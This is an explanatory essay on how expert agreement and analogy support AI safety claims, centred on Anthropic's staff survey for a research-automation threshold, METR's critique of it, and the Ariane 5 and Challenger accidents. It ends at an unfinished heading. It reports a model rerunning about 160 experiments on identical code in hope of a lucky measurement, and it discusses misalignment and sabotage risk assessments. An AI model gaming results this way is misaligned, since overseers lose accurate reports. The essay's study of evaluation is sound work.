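# How far unanimous expert judgement and analogy support confidence in AI safety claims

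## What does it mean to be confident that an AI system is safe?

AI safety assurance means giving good reasons to believe that an AI system will not cause certain harms, or will cause them only very rarely. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have done similar work for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have more recently begun to publish their own reasons. In a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

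A safety claim states that a given system, used in a given way, will not cause a given harm more often than some rate. Occasionally a measurement or a proof settles whether such a claim is true. More often neither does, and developers turn to expert judgement and argument by analogy. Expert judgement is the opinion of people with relevant experience. Argument by analogy means inferring that a new system has some property because it resembles an earlier system that had it.

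### An invented example

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. It resembles one the developer released earlier, which ran for a year without serious harm. The developer asks 16 specialists whether the new model is safe to deploy, and all 16 say it is.

This case is hypothetical, and so are the numbers attached to it below. Its ingredients are not far-fetched, though. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the supporting claims is that experience with the company's prior models makes a severe and pervasive form of misalignment unlikely in its newer ones. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

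The statement "The model is safe" leaves out three things a listener needs to know: the rate of harm, the confidence (the probability that the claim is true), and the grounds (the reasons that make this confidence sensible). The 16 specialists said "safe" without specifying whether they meant one serious accident in a hundred years of operation or one in a million. Here the grounds are resemblance and agreement. The developer might also have had a demonstration, meaning support such as test results or a proof, which other people can check without trusting whoever produced it.

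Rate and confidence are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates them with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. She has been wrong one time in 20 when predicting sun, so she can say she is 95% confident in this forecast. The 95% describes the reliability of her forecasts rather than the weather, and somebody can check it against her record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

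A developer has some freedom to trade the strength of a safety claim for confidence in it. As Barrett and colleagues point out, it can make a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no risk of cyberattack, and accept lower confidence in it. Or it can claim only that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than some percentage, and have more confidence in that.

A risk rating and the confidence behind it can change independently, but published ratings don't always include both. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research and development "very low". It rated the risk that its models would help well-resourced groups to make novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", the only rating in the summary table that included a statement about confidence. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks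 rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". In a separate assessment of an unreleased model, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety documents, illustrate the differences between rate, confidence and grounds. Reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if it had not known that the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That knowledge made METR more confident in the risk level it endorsed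 but did not change the level. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the February report and found that the report did not give adequate grounds for its "very low" conclusion. A claim can be true despite poor support, but a decision-maker who has only that support cannot tell whether it is true.

### "Very low risk" at 90% and at 99.99%

Suppose the 16 specialists explain that by "safe" they mean the chance of a catastrophe in a year of deployment is at most one in a million. How much does it matter whether they are 90% or 99.99% confident of this?

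Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, give a way to work it out. They write about software in safety-critical machinery, and they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which lets test data and expert opinion go on the same scale. Let *y* be the claimed rate and *x* the doubt, that is, one minus the confidence. With probability 1 − *x* the claim is true and the chance of harm is at most *y*. With probability *x* the claim is false, and then nobody has said anything about the chance of harm. The most cautious assumption is that harm is certain. The overall chance of harm is therefore at most

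(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The table applies this formula to the invented claim. Its last column uses a milder assumption, also invented, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the specialists are wrong.

| Confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000,000 a year" | Overall yearly risk if a false claim means certain harm | Overall yearly risk if a false claim means 1 in 1,000 |
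|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 99.99% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 910,000 |

At 90% confidence, the top row would be almost the same if the specialists had said one in a billion instead of one in a million, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong. At 99.99% confidence, the claimed rate starts to matter, but only under the milder assumption.

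Claiming a low failure rate for a system requires very high confidence. Suppose a system must fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, and its assessors try to show this by arguing for a stronger claim, that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that the assessors would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. If the requirement were one failure in 100,000 uses, they would need more than 99.999%. The researchers doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

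This is a worst case, as they acknowledge, but a less severe model supports the same conclusion. Two assessors might both think that a system's most likely failure rate is 0.003 per use, with one fairly sure and the other not. A failure rate cannot fall below zero, but it can be many times higher than expected, so extra uncertainty stretches the distribution mostly upwards. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, the average failure rate is 0.004 for a narrow spread of belief and 0.01 for a wide one, so the less certain assessor expects two and a half times as many failures despite having the same best guess.

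Under long-standing British safety practice, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study group on computers in the nuclear industry, to which two of the three authors belonged, proposed that people should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that a safety claim is true. The proposal had not been widely adopted by 2007.

### How evidence should change confidence

If confidence is a probability, then Bayes' rule fixes how far a new piece of evidence should move it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "safe" mean that "safe" is nine times as probable as "not safe", which is a probability of 90%. The rule is:

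posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1 before we ask an expert, and that she says "safe" for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Her answer of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, so it raises the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 100 are not. She approves 810 of the safe ones and 30 of the unsafe ones, a ratio of 27 to 1.

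If she had said "not safe", the ratio would have been 10/70, and the odds would have dropped to 9 to 7, a probability of only 56%. With these numbers, her warning moves the odds by a factor of seven and her approval by a factor of three, because she approves most models.

The value of an expert's approval depends most on how often she approves unsafe models. If she approved 3% of them instead of 30%, she would be 30 times as likely to approve a safe model as an unsafe one. If she approved 90% of them, the same as for safe models, that ratio would be 1 and her approval would carry no information, however sincere or well qualified she was. In practice, the developer has to estimate these percentages from a record of past judgements on systems whose safety later became clear.

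Raising confidence from 90% to 99.99% means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, which takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,111. Sixteen expert approvals may fall short of this, because their ratios multiply in full only if the experts do not share errors that lead many of them to the same wrong answer.

By the same rule, the earlier model's year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the new model's risk of catastrophe is low, even if the two models are identical and the year counts fully. A clean year has a probability of 99.9999% if the true yearly risk is one in a million, and 99.9% if it is one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is about 1.001, so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the lower risk barely change. Even when the alternative is a yearly risk of one in ten, the clean year only raises the odds to 10 to 1. It would be much better evidence about frequent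 harms, which would have shown up many times in a year of heavy use.

### Severe harms need more confidence and leave less data

The worse the harm, the less doubt is tolerable. If there is a 1% chance that a safety claim is false, and we assume as before that harm is certain if it is, the expected loss is 0.1 deaths for an accident that kills ten people and 100,000 deaths for one that kills ten million. Reducing the second figure to 0.1 would require cutting the doubt to one in a hundred million. Methods of weighing harm other than expected deaths tend to be even stricter about irreversible harms, because learning from failure doesn't help if the first failure is final.

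Engineers express confidence in a system's safety through the failure rates they will accept. Commercial aviation regulations require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into about one failure in a billion flight hours. For AI that might pose a risk to humanity's existence, they suggest one in a trillion, though they call all such allocations speculative. Established industries also have standards that specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for the most advanced AI models, so their developers must decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

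Testing cannot, in practice, establish rates this low. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is only about even. Testers would therefore need about a billion hours of failure-free operation to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate this at around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. The calculation also assumes that future conditions will match those in the test.

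Aircraft makers avoid this problem by not relying on testing alone. They also examine the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults, which lets the same number of failure-free hours support a longer forecast. By Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, 95% confidence that a system is free of faults makes the forecast about ten times as long. Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach is not currently possible for machine learning, because training produces the system's behaviour and its inner workings are opaque. Even if they are wrong, the approach is certainly much harder to apply to machine learning than to a flight computer.

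The rest of the case for safety depends on expert judgement. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expected judgement to remain important even for conventional software, since it is rarely possible to be certain that a safety claim is true. Claims about AI rely on it more heavily. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carried at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years. There is no record of past AI catastrophes long enough to calculate such probabilities from.

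In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes building one as a common way to make expert judgement explicit. Critics can then check some of that judgement, because they can see which steps rest on data and which on opinion.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. The proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases no tester would think to try, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions hold and whether the property is the one that matters.

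## Where have AI developers relied on their experts' agreement to rule out a danger?

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after deciding that the model could not take over the job of a junior researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do the job. The case is close to the invented one. Outsiders can follow it in some detail because Anthropic published how the 16 first answered and METR later saw the questions.

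### Why the tests no longer settled it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. A model would cross Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk could not keep up. Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed the threshold, the company would identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them.

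Anthropic had built a set of research tasks, such as making machine-learning code run faster, to help judge whether a model had reached the threshold. It had also estimated how long a human expert would need to reach a given score on them. A model that failed at tasks that take an expert a few hours could hardly do a researcher's whole job, so failure was good evidence that it was below the threshold. Success was much weaker evidence that a model was above it, because the job also involves weeks of loosely defined work that the tasks leave out.

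Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated in its *System Card* (2026), the document published with the model, that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, where a fourfold gain represented four to eight hours of expert work. It fell short on some tasks; for example, the compiler it wrote passed 66% of the complex checks, below the required 90%. But Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the danger out, and expected to stop using them.

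Even the tests relied partly on judgement. On a second set of research tasks, the model scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 mark for a junior researcher. The tests' designer had set that mark by judgement, as Anthropic explained in its February risk report, so a score slightly above or below it would have meant little.

The result rose from 190-fold to 427-fold when only the scaffold, the software around the model, changed. A test with today's scaffold therefore could not show what the model would do with a better one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its current tools were limiting the model, so it asked its staff to forecast what better tools would change.

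### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic asked the 16 people it surveyed whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. It deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, because its previous surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that the wider sample had a drawback, because people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well.

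At first, 11 of the 16 staff asked said this was unlikely. The other five, nearly a third, gave answers that suggested danger. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic contacted all five. By its account, several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one; some said, for example, that the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, rated the model's abilities lower than before. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement within three months.

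This explanation is plausible, because someone who says that a model can replace a researcher but cannot manage a week's work has probably misread one of the questions. However, Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against the model. It wrote only that it would expect a model above the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses", so it had to decide whether five out of 16 was "many" after it had seen the answers.

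Staff's written comments are more informative than the count. They reported that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new and lost track of context in large bodies of code. Several also thought that it had enough "raw power" for the job, and that with some help it sometimes finished a week of junior work in less than a day. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences in their work, but people who disagree this much about a model's current usefulness have little shared basis for forecasting what it will do in three months.

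Anthropic called the case for this finding "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. The report made a wrong finding less harmful, and it deserves some weight in judging the decision.

The February risk report included less of this doubt. The survey's entry in its table of evidence reads "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and omits the five first answers and the conversations. Anthropic based its "very low" rating for automated research on the model's limited abilities.

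### METR's objections

Anthropic privately shared the survey questions for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer to the central question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. METR classed this as a significant issue because the answers alone left the probability anywhere between 0% and 50%.

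METR thought the survey's wording might also have biased the answers, though it considered this a minor issue. The title included the name of the safeguard level at stake, and the first line described staff's answers as a main input to ruling that level "out or in". METR did not object to telling people what a survey is for, but thought the title and first line might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the danger out. The central question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR thought this label might anchor staff to low estimates of the model's abilities.

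METR worried that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five staff hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Following up on only one kind of answer can distort a count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 12 of 16 people think a danger unlikely and four think it likely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count is then ten for "unlikely" and six for "likely". If the organisers speak only to the six, three of them correct themselves, and the count becomes 13 to three. The true split is 12 to four, but nobody checks with the person who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all 16.

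One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one gave no direct answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. In May 2026, it published that review alongside a second version, which left out the objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

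Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not fully automate AI research, the risk was low for the time being. METR pointed out that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that models would automate AI research before dangerous work in other fields, so it treated AI research as an early warning for those fields. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

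METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of science. The lack of reports is good evidence, because if the model could do a researcher's job, many users would have seen it do so often. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

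Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. It had its saturated tests, its staff's survey answers and comments, and some early monitoring of the pace of progress, which it had little confidence in. The conclusion seems to have been correct, but METR's agreement three months later does not show that the survey was a good way to reach it.

METR was not fully independent in this review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants to limit this power in future to removing sensitive information. METR also drew on private material from its work on the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

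### What no dissent in 16 can show

Suppose the reported result of 0 dissenters in 16 is accurate, and that Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a large pool of similar staff. If a fraction *p* of the pool would dissent, the chance of finding no dissenter among 16 is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. So, at 95% confidence, at most about 17% of the pool would dissent.

Leaving out the one missing answer raises the limit only slightly, to 18%. The follow-ups make a much larger difference. Before anyone spoke to the dissenters, there were five in 16, which is compatible with as many as 55% of such staff dissenting, at the same level of confidence.

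A larger survey would tighten these limits, and about 300 responses without a dissenter would bring the figure down to 1%. But that figure limits how many staff might disagree, which doesn't tell us how likely the model is to be dangerous. If every employee privately saw a 40% chance that the model would become a replacement for a junior researcher within three months, they would all tick "below 50%", and a survey of the entire company would find no dissent. Taking their private estimates at face value, we could be only 60% confident that the model would not become such a replacement in that time. This is presumably why METR treated the small sample as a minor issue and the missing lower options as a significant one.

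METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (below 1%)" or letting people write in any percentage. If all 15 had chosen the below-1% option, the result would have been much stronger evidence, provided that their probability estimates were reliable. METR doubted that they were, based on its own trial of how AI tools affect developers' productivity. The staff also work for the same company and use the same tools, so they may well make the same errors.

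Nobody knows how often staff would say "unlikely" about a model that turned out to be able to do the job, so nobody can assign a likelihood ratio to their agreement.

### From a survey to one officer's judgement

For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed both the threshold for automated research and the evidence it used. It had a new policy by the time it published the model's system card in April 2026. Under that policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Both conditions are much more demanding than doing the job of one junior researcher.

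Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had in February, but it published them without doing so. Those five people were 28% of the group, close to the 31% in the first answers about Opus 4.6, but the result published in February, after the discussions, was zero.

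In April, Anthropic relied mainly on its heavy daily use of the model instead of the survey. The model did not seem close to being able to replace its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for applying the company's policy, made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic called the judgement informed but "inherently difficult" to make transparent to others. It may well be better informed than the survey, since the officer could ask follow-up questions and watch the model in use, but outsiders can check less of it. METR could find fault with the February survey because it had fixed questions and recorded answers.

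To illustrate the basis for this judgement, Anthropic described several of the model's failures. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how a piece of software behaved, when a single test would have settled the question. In a third, it ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. A good researcher would not make these mistakes, so they count against the idea that the model could replace one. But Anthropic chose them as illustrations, so we cannot infer from them how often the model fails in these ways.

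The company also introduced a measurement that combined the results of many tests into a single score and compared recent growth in that score with earlier growth. If progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up, so steady growth would rule out the danger without relying on anyone's opinion. But according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, growth for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date used to divide the earlier period from the later one.

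Anthropic then had to explain the acceleration, and it attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing the research. This may be right, but it is again a judgement. Once a model does well enough on a measure meant to rule out a danger, someone has to argue on other grounds that the danger is absent. The same thing had happened with the research tasks two months earlier. Anthropic said it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgement.

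In May, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and concluded from this comparison that the risk of catastrophe remained low with current safeguards. The inference is reasonable, but any uncertainty in the finding for Mythos Preview also applies to the finding for Opus 4.8.

In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. This gave the judgement some outside support, which is an improvement on February, when outside evidence came only after the release.

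By August the company had more signs that AI was speeding up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's statement that its research was significantly faster with AI assistance, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. The threshold is roughly a doubling. Judging whether the company has reached it requires comparing its actual progress with the progress it would have made without its models. Nobody can observe the latter. Staff can estimate it, but METR distrusts this kind of estimate.

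The August risk report also contained scores on a test of how far models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists them as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, which Axios describes as a model that Anthropic does not plan to release. These scores are useful because others can track them over time. Mythos 5 scored below the earlier Mythos Preview, which suggests that the test is noisy or covers only part of what makes a model useful in research.

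Anthropic had reworded its thresholds again by then. thezvi found the new wording on automated research acceptable, if harder to follow, but expects that developers will generally adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Any one change may be justified, but the February, April and August findings that a model had not crossed the threshold used different wordings of it, so they don't amount to a track record. No one outside the company checked the August report at Anthropic's request, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for an external review, had not done so.

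### Chemical and biological weapons

When its tests could no longer rule out a danger, Anthropic did not always look for other grounds to do so. In 2025 it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards against weapons misuse of Claude Opus 4, so it applied them. Axios reported that OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer that acts this way does not need its experts to agree that a model is safe, but it may end up delaying or adding safeguards to a model that is harmless.

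This approach also depends on the safeguards working, and experts who agree about what a model can do may still be wrong about whether its safeguards protect the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters and downgraded a safety verdict that the company had given itself in February.

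Anthropic has two thresholds in this area, and it has continued to rule out the danger covered by the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. In June it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September it ruled out the danger for Claude Mythos 5.1 as well, based largely on expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model at length and judge how much its answers would help someone trying to cause harm.

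Red-teaming is better evidence than a staff survey in one respect, because the specialists judge particular answers from the model, which other specialists could judge again. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but they thought the finding depended far too heavily on a small number of people. By their reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three agreed and were a random sample, up to 63% of comparable experts could disagree with them, by the calculation used above for the staff survey.

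The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests. Anthropic compared the model with human specialists on a design task, and the reviewers estimated that the humans had resources worth two to ten times as much as the model's. Models often do better on hard tasks with larger budgets, so the test may have understated this model's ability. Rerunning it with a larger budget would show whether it did, without relying on expert opinion.

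The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of this finding, though outside groups had examined a near-final version of the model for other dangers, including those from autonomous action. The public cannot repeat the experts' work on this danger, because much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. The reviewers therefore asked for an assessment by a third party with access to the private data. They pointed to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had already assessed a recent Anthropic risk report with such access.

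## When does resemblance to a past system support a safety conclusion?

Besides the specialists' agreement, the developer in the invented example relies on the new model's resemblance to an earlier one. That resemblance supports a safety conclusion only if the features the two models share help explain why the earlier one was safe. Any two language models have similar architectures and overlapping training data, and a model that would help someone make a weapon may share both with one that would refuse.

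### How philosophers analyse analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), divided a comparison between two things into three parts. The positive analogy consists of the properties we know they share, the negative analogy of those we know they don't, and the neutral analogy of those we haven't yet been able to place in either group. One of her examples was the model of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Balls and molecules both move and collide (positive), but only balls have colours (negative). Physicists could learn something new only from the neutral part, by asking whether molecules share other properties of billiard balls.

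In these terms, harmlessness is part of the neutral analogy between the old model and the new one. A long list of other similarities doesn't establish whether the new model is harmless too. Hesse therefore also required a causal link, within the familiar system, between the shared properties and the property being inferred.

Paul Bartha developed this idea into two conditions in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). First, the shared features must already be connected, in the familiar case, to the property we want to infer. Second, the same connection must be able to hold in the new case, which means that no known difference would break it. Suppose a climbing rope has held many falls, and a shop sells another of the same fibre, thickness and colour. The fibre and thickness give us a reason to trust the second rope because they explain why the first one held, but the colour does not. If the second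 rope has been lying in battery acid, the connection between fibre and strength no longer holds for it.

An argument that meets both conditions is plausible in Bartha's sense, meaning that it deserves to be taken seriously, but this justifies far less than 99.99% confidence in its conclusion.

John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, set out in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the strength of an inference depends entirely on facts about its particular subject. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. Although they have the same form, the first is excellent and the second is poor, because bismuth is a chemical element and "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

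Norton's view is little help when the relevant facts are missing, which is often when people turn to analogy. Bartha's conditions at least indicate which facts to look for. Neither Norton nor Bartha gives any weight to the sheer number of similarities, and for judging safety claims this shared point matters more than their disagreement.

Their work suggests four questions to ask of a safety argument by analogy, in this order:

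1. Which mechanism made the old system safe?
2. Is that mechanism present in the new system?
3. What differs between the two systems, or between the conditions in which people use them?
4. Could any of those differences defeat the mechanism?

The order matters because nobody can tell which differences are important without knowing what they might interfere with. A bad answer shows that the old system's record provides little evidence about the new system, not that the new system is dangerous. The same questions apply to looser comparisons, such as comparing AI systems to human employees or arguing that safety cases will suit AI because other industries use them.

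### "Proven in use"

Engineers sometimes try to rely on a system's operating record instead of explaining the mechanism. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a category called "proven in use" for components that have run long enough elsewhere to justify reusing them.

The calculation behind it is short. Suppose that failures happen at random at a constant average rate, with a mean of *T* hours between them. The chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/*T*). For 99% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least *T*, the failure-free run must be so long that a system with a mean of exactly *T* would have had only a 1% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*t*/*T*) equal to 0.01 gives

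*t* = *T* × ln 100 ≈ 4.6*T*.

Supporting a claim that the mean time to failure is 100,000 hours takes about 460,000 hours of operation without a failure. That is over 52 years for a single copy, or about six months for a hundred copies running at once.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating software, puts the figure at nearly 500,000 hours. It describes the result as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without failing, which is more than the calculation supports. A system with a mean of 100,000 hours between failures has only a 37% chance of running for 100,000 hours without failing. 100,000 hours is also the standard's lowest reliability level for critical hardware.

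The record also applies to the intended use only under strict conditions. The software must be exactly the same version throughout. The environment and the mix of inputs must match those of the intended use. Someone must have noticed every failure, because a single failure raises the 4.6 in the formula to 6.6. If programmers then fix the fault, they have made a new version and the count starts again.

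According to the chapter, we cannot relax these conditions slightly and accept only slightly less confidence, because software is full of sharp choice points where a small change in input sends the program down a different path. The chapter describes the standard's guidance as all but inapplicable to most software. A language model has few explicit branches of that kind, but a small change in the wording of a request can still turn a refusal into an answer. Developers also update their models often, and users keep finding new uses for them.

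These conditions let assessors answer the four questions without knowing the mechanism that kept the past system safe. If nothing has changed, that mechanism must still be present. Once something changes, assessors need to know what the mechanism was.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

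The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

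The routine had been safe on Ariane 4 because that rocket gained horizontal speed slowly enough for the number to fit. The developers had identified seven conversions that might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged those values to be physically limited or to have a large margin of safety.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference unit, so the people responsible for its software lacked the data to see that this difference would make the unit fail. The inquiry board found that a ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the fault.

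The routine had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked. Leaving working software alone is usually sensible, but in this case the conditions of use had changed.

### Challenger

Ariane 4 had a clean record, but under flight conditions that differed from Ariane 5's. Managers took the space shuttle's record before the loss of Challenger as reassurance, even though it contained warnings.

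The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster-rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, engineers first found O-ring damage after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, and found more on later flights. But all 24 earlier missions had returned safely, and managers at NASA and at the boosters' manufacturer came to accept the damage as a normal risk.

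The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when a cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that the erosion was "a clue that something was wrong". He compared it to a beam in a bridge cracking a third of the way through under its ordinary load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

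Nobody understood why the erosion had stopped where it did, so the officials had no basis for saying that it would stop there the next time. The safe returns were weak evidence of safety by themselves. Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights in a row have a probability of 79% on the engineers' figure and 99.98% on the managers', so such a record favours the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3.

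The record did contain evidence that the difference in temperature mattered. Challenger's failed joint was at about −2°C, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 12°C. The night before, the manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching below 12°C, but their managers overruled them. Among flights with damaged seals, the damage seemed unrelated to temperature, but the commission found a clear pattern when it included the undamaged flights. All four launches at 17°C or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 launches at 19°C or above.

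The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft later leaned on long service in much the same way.

### Google's rule for the next model

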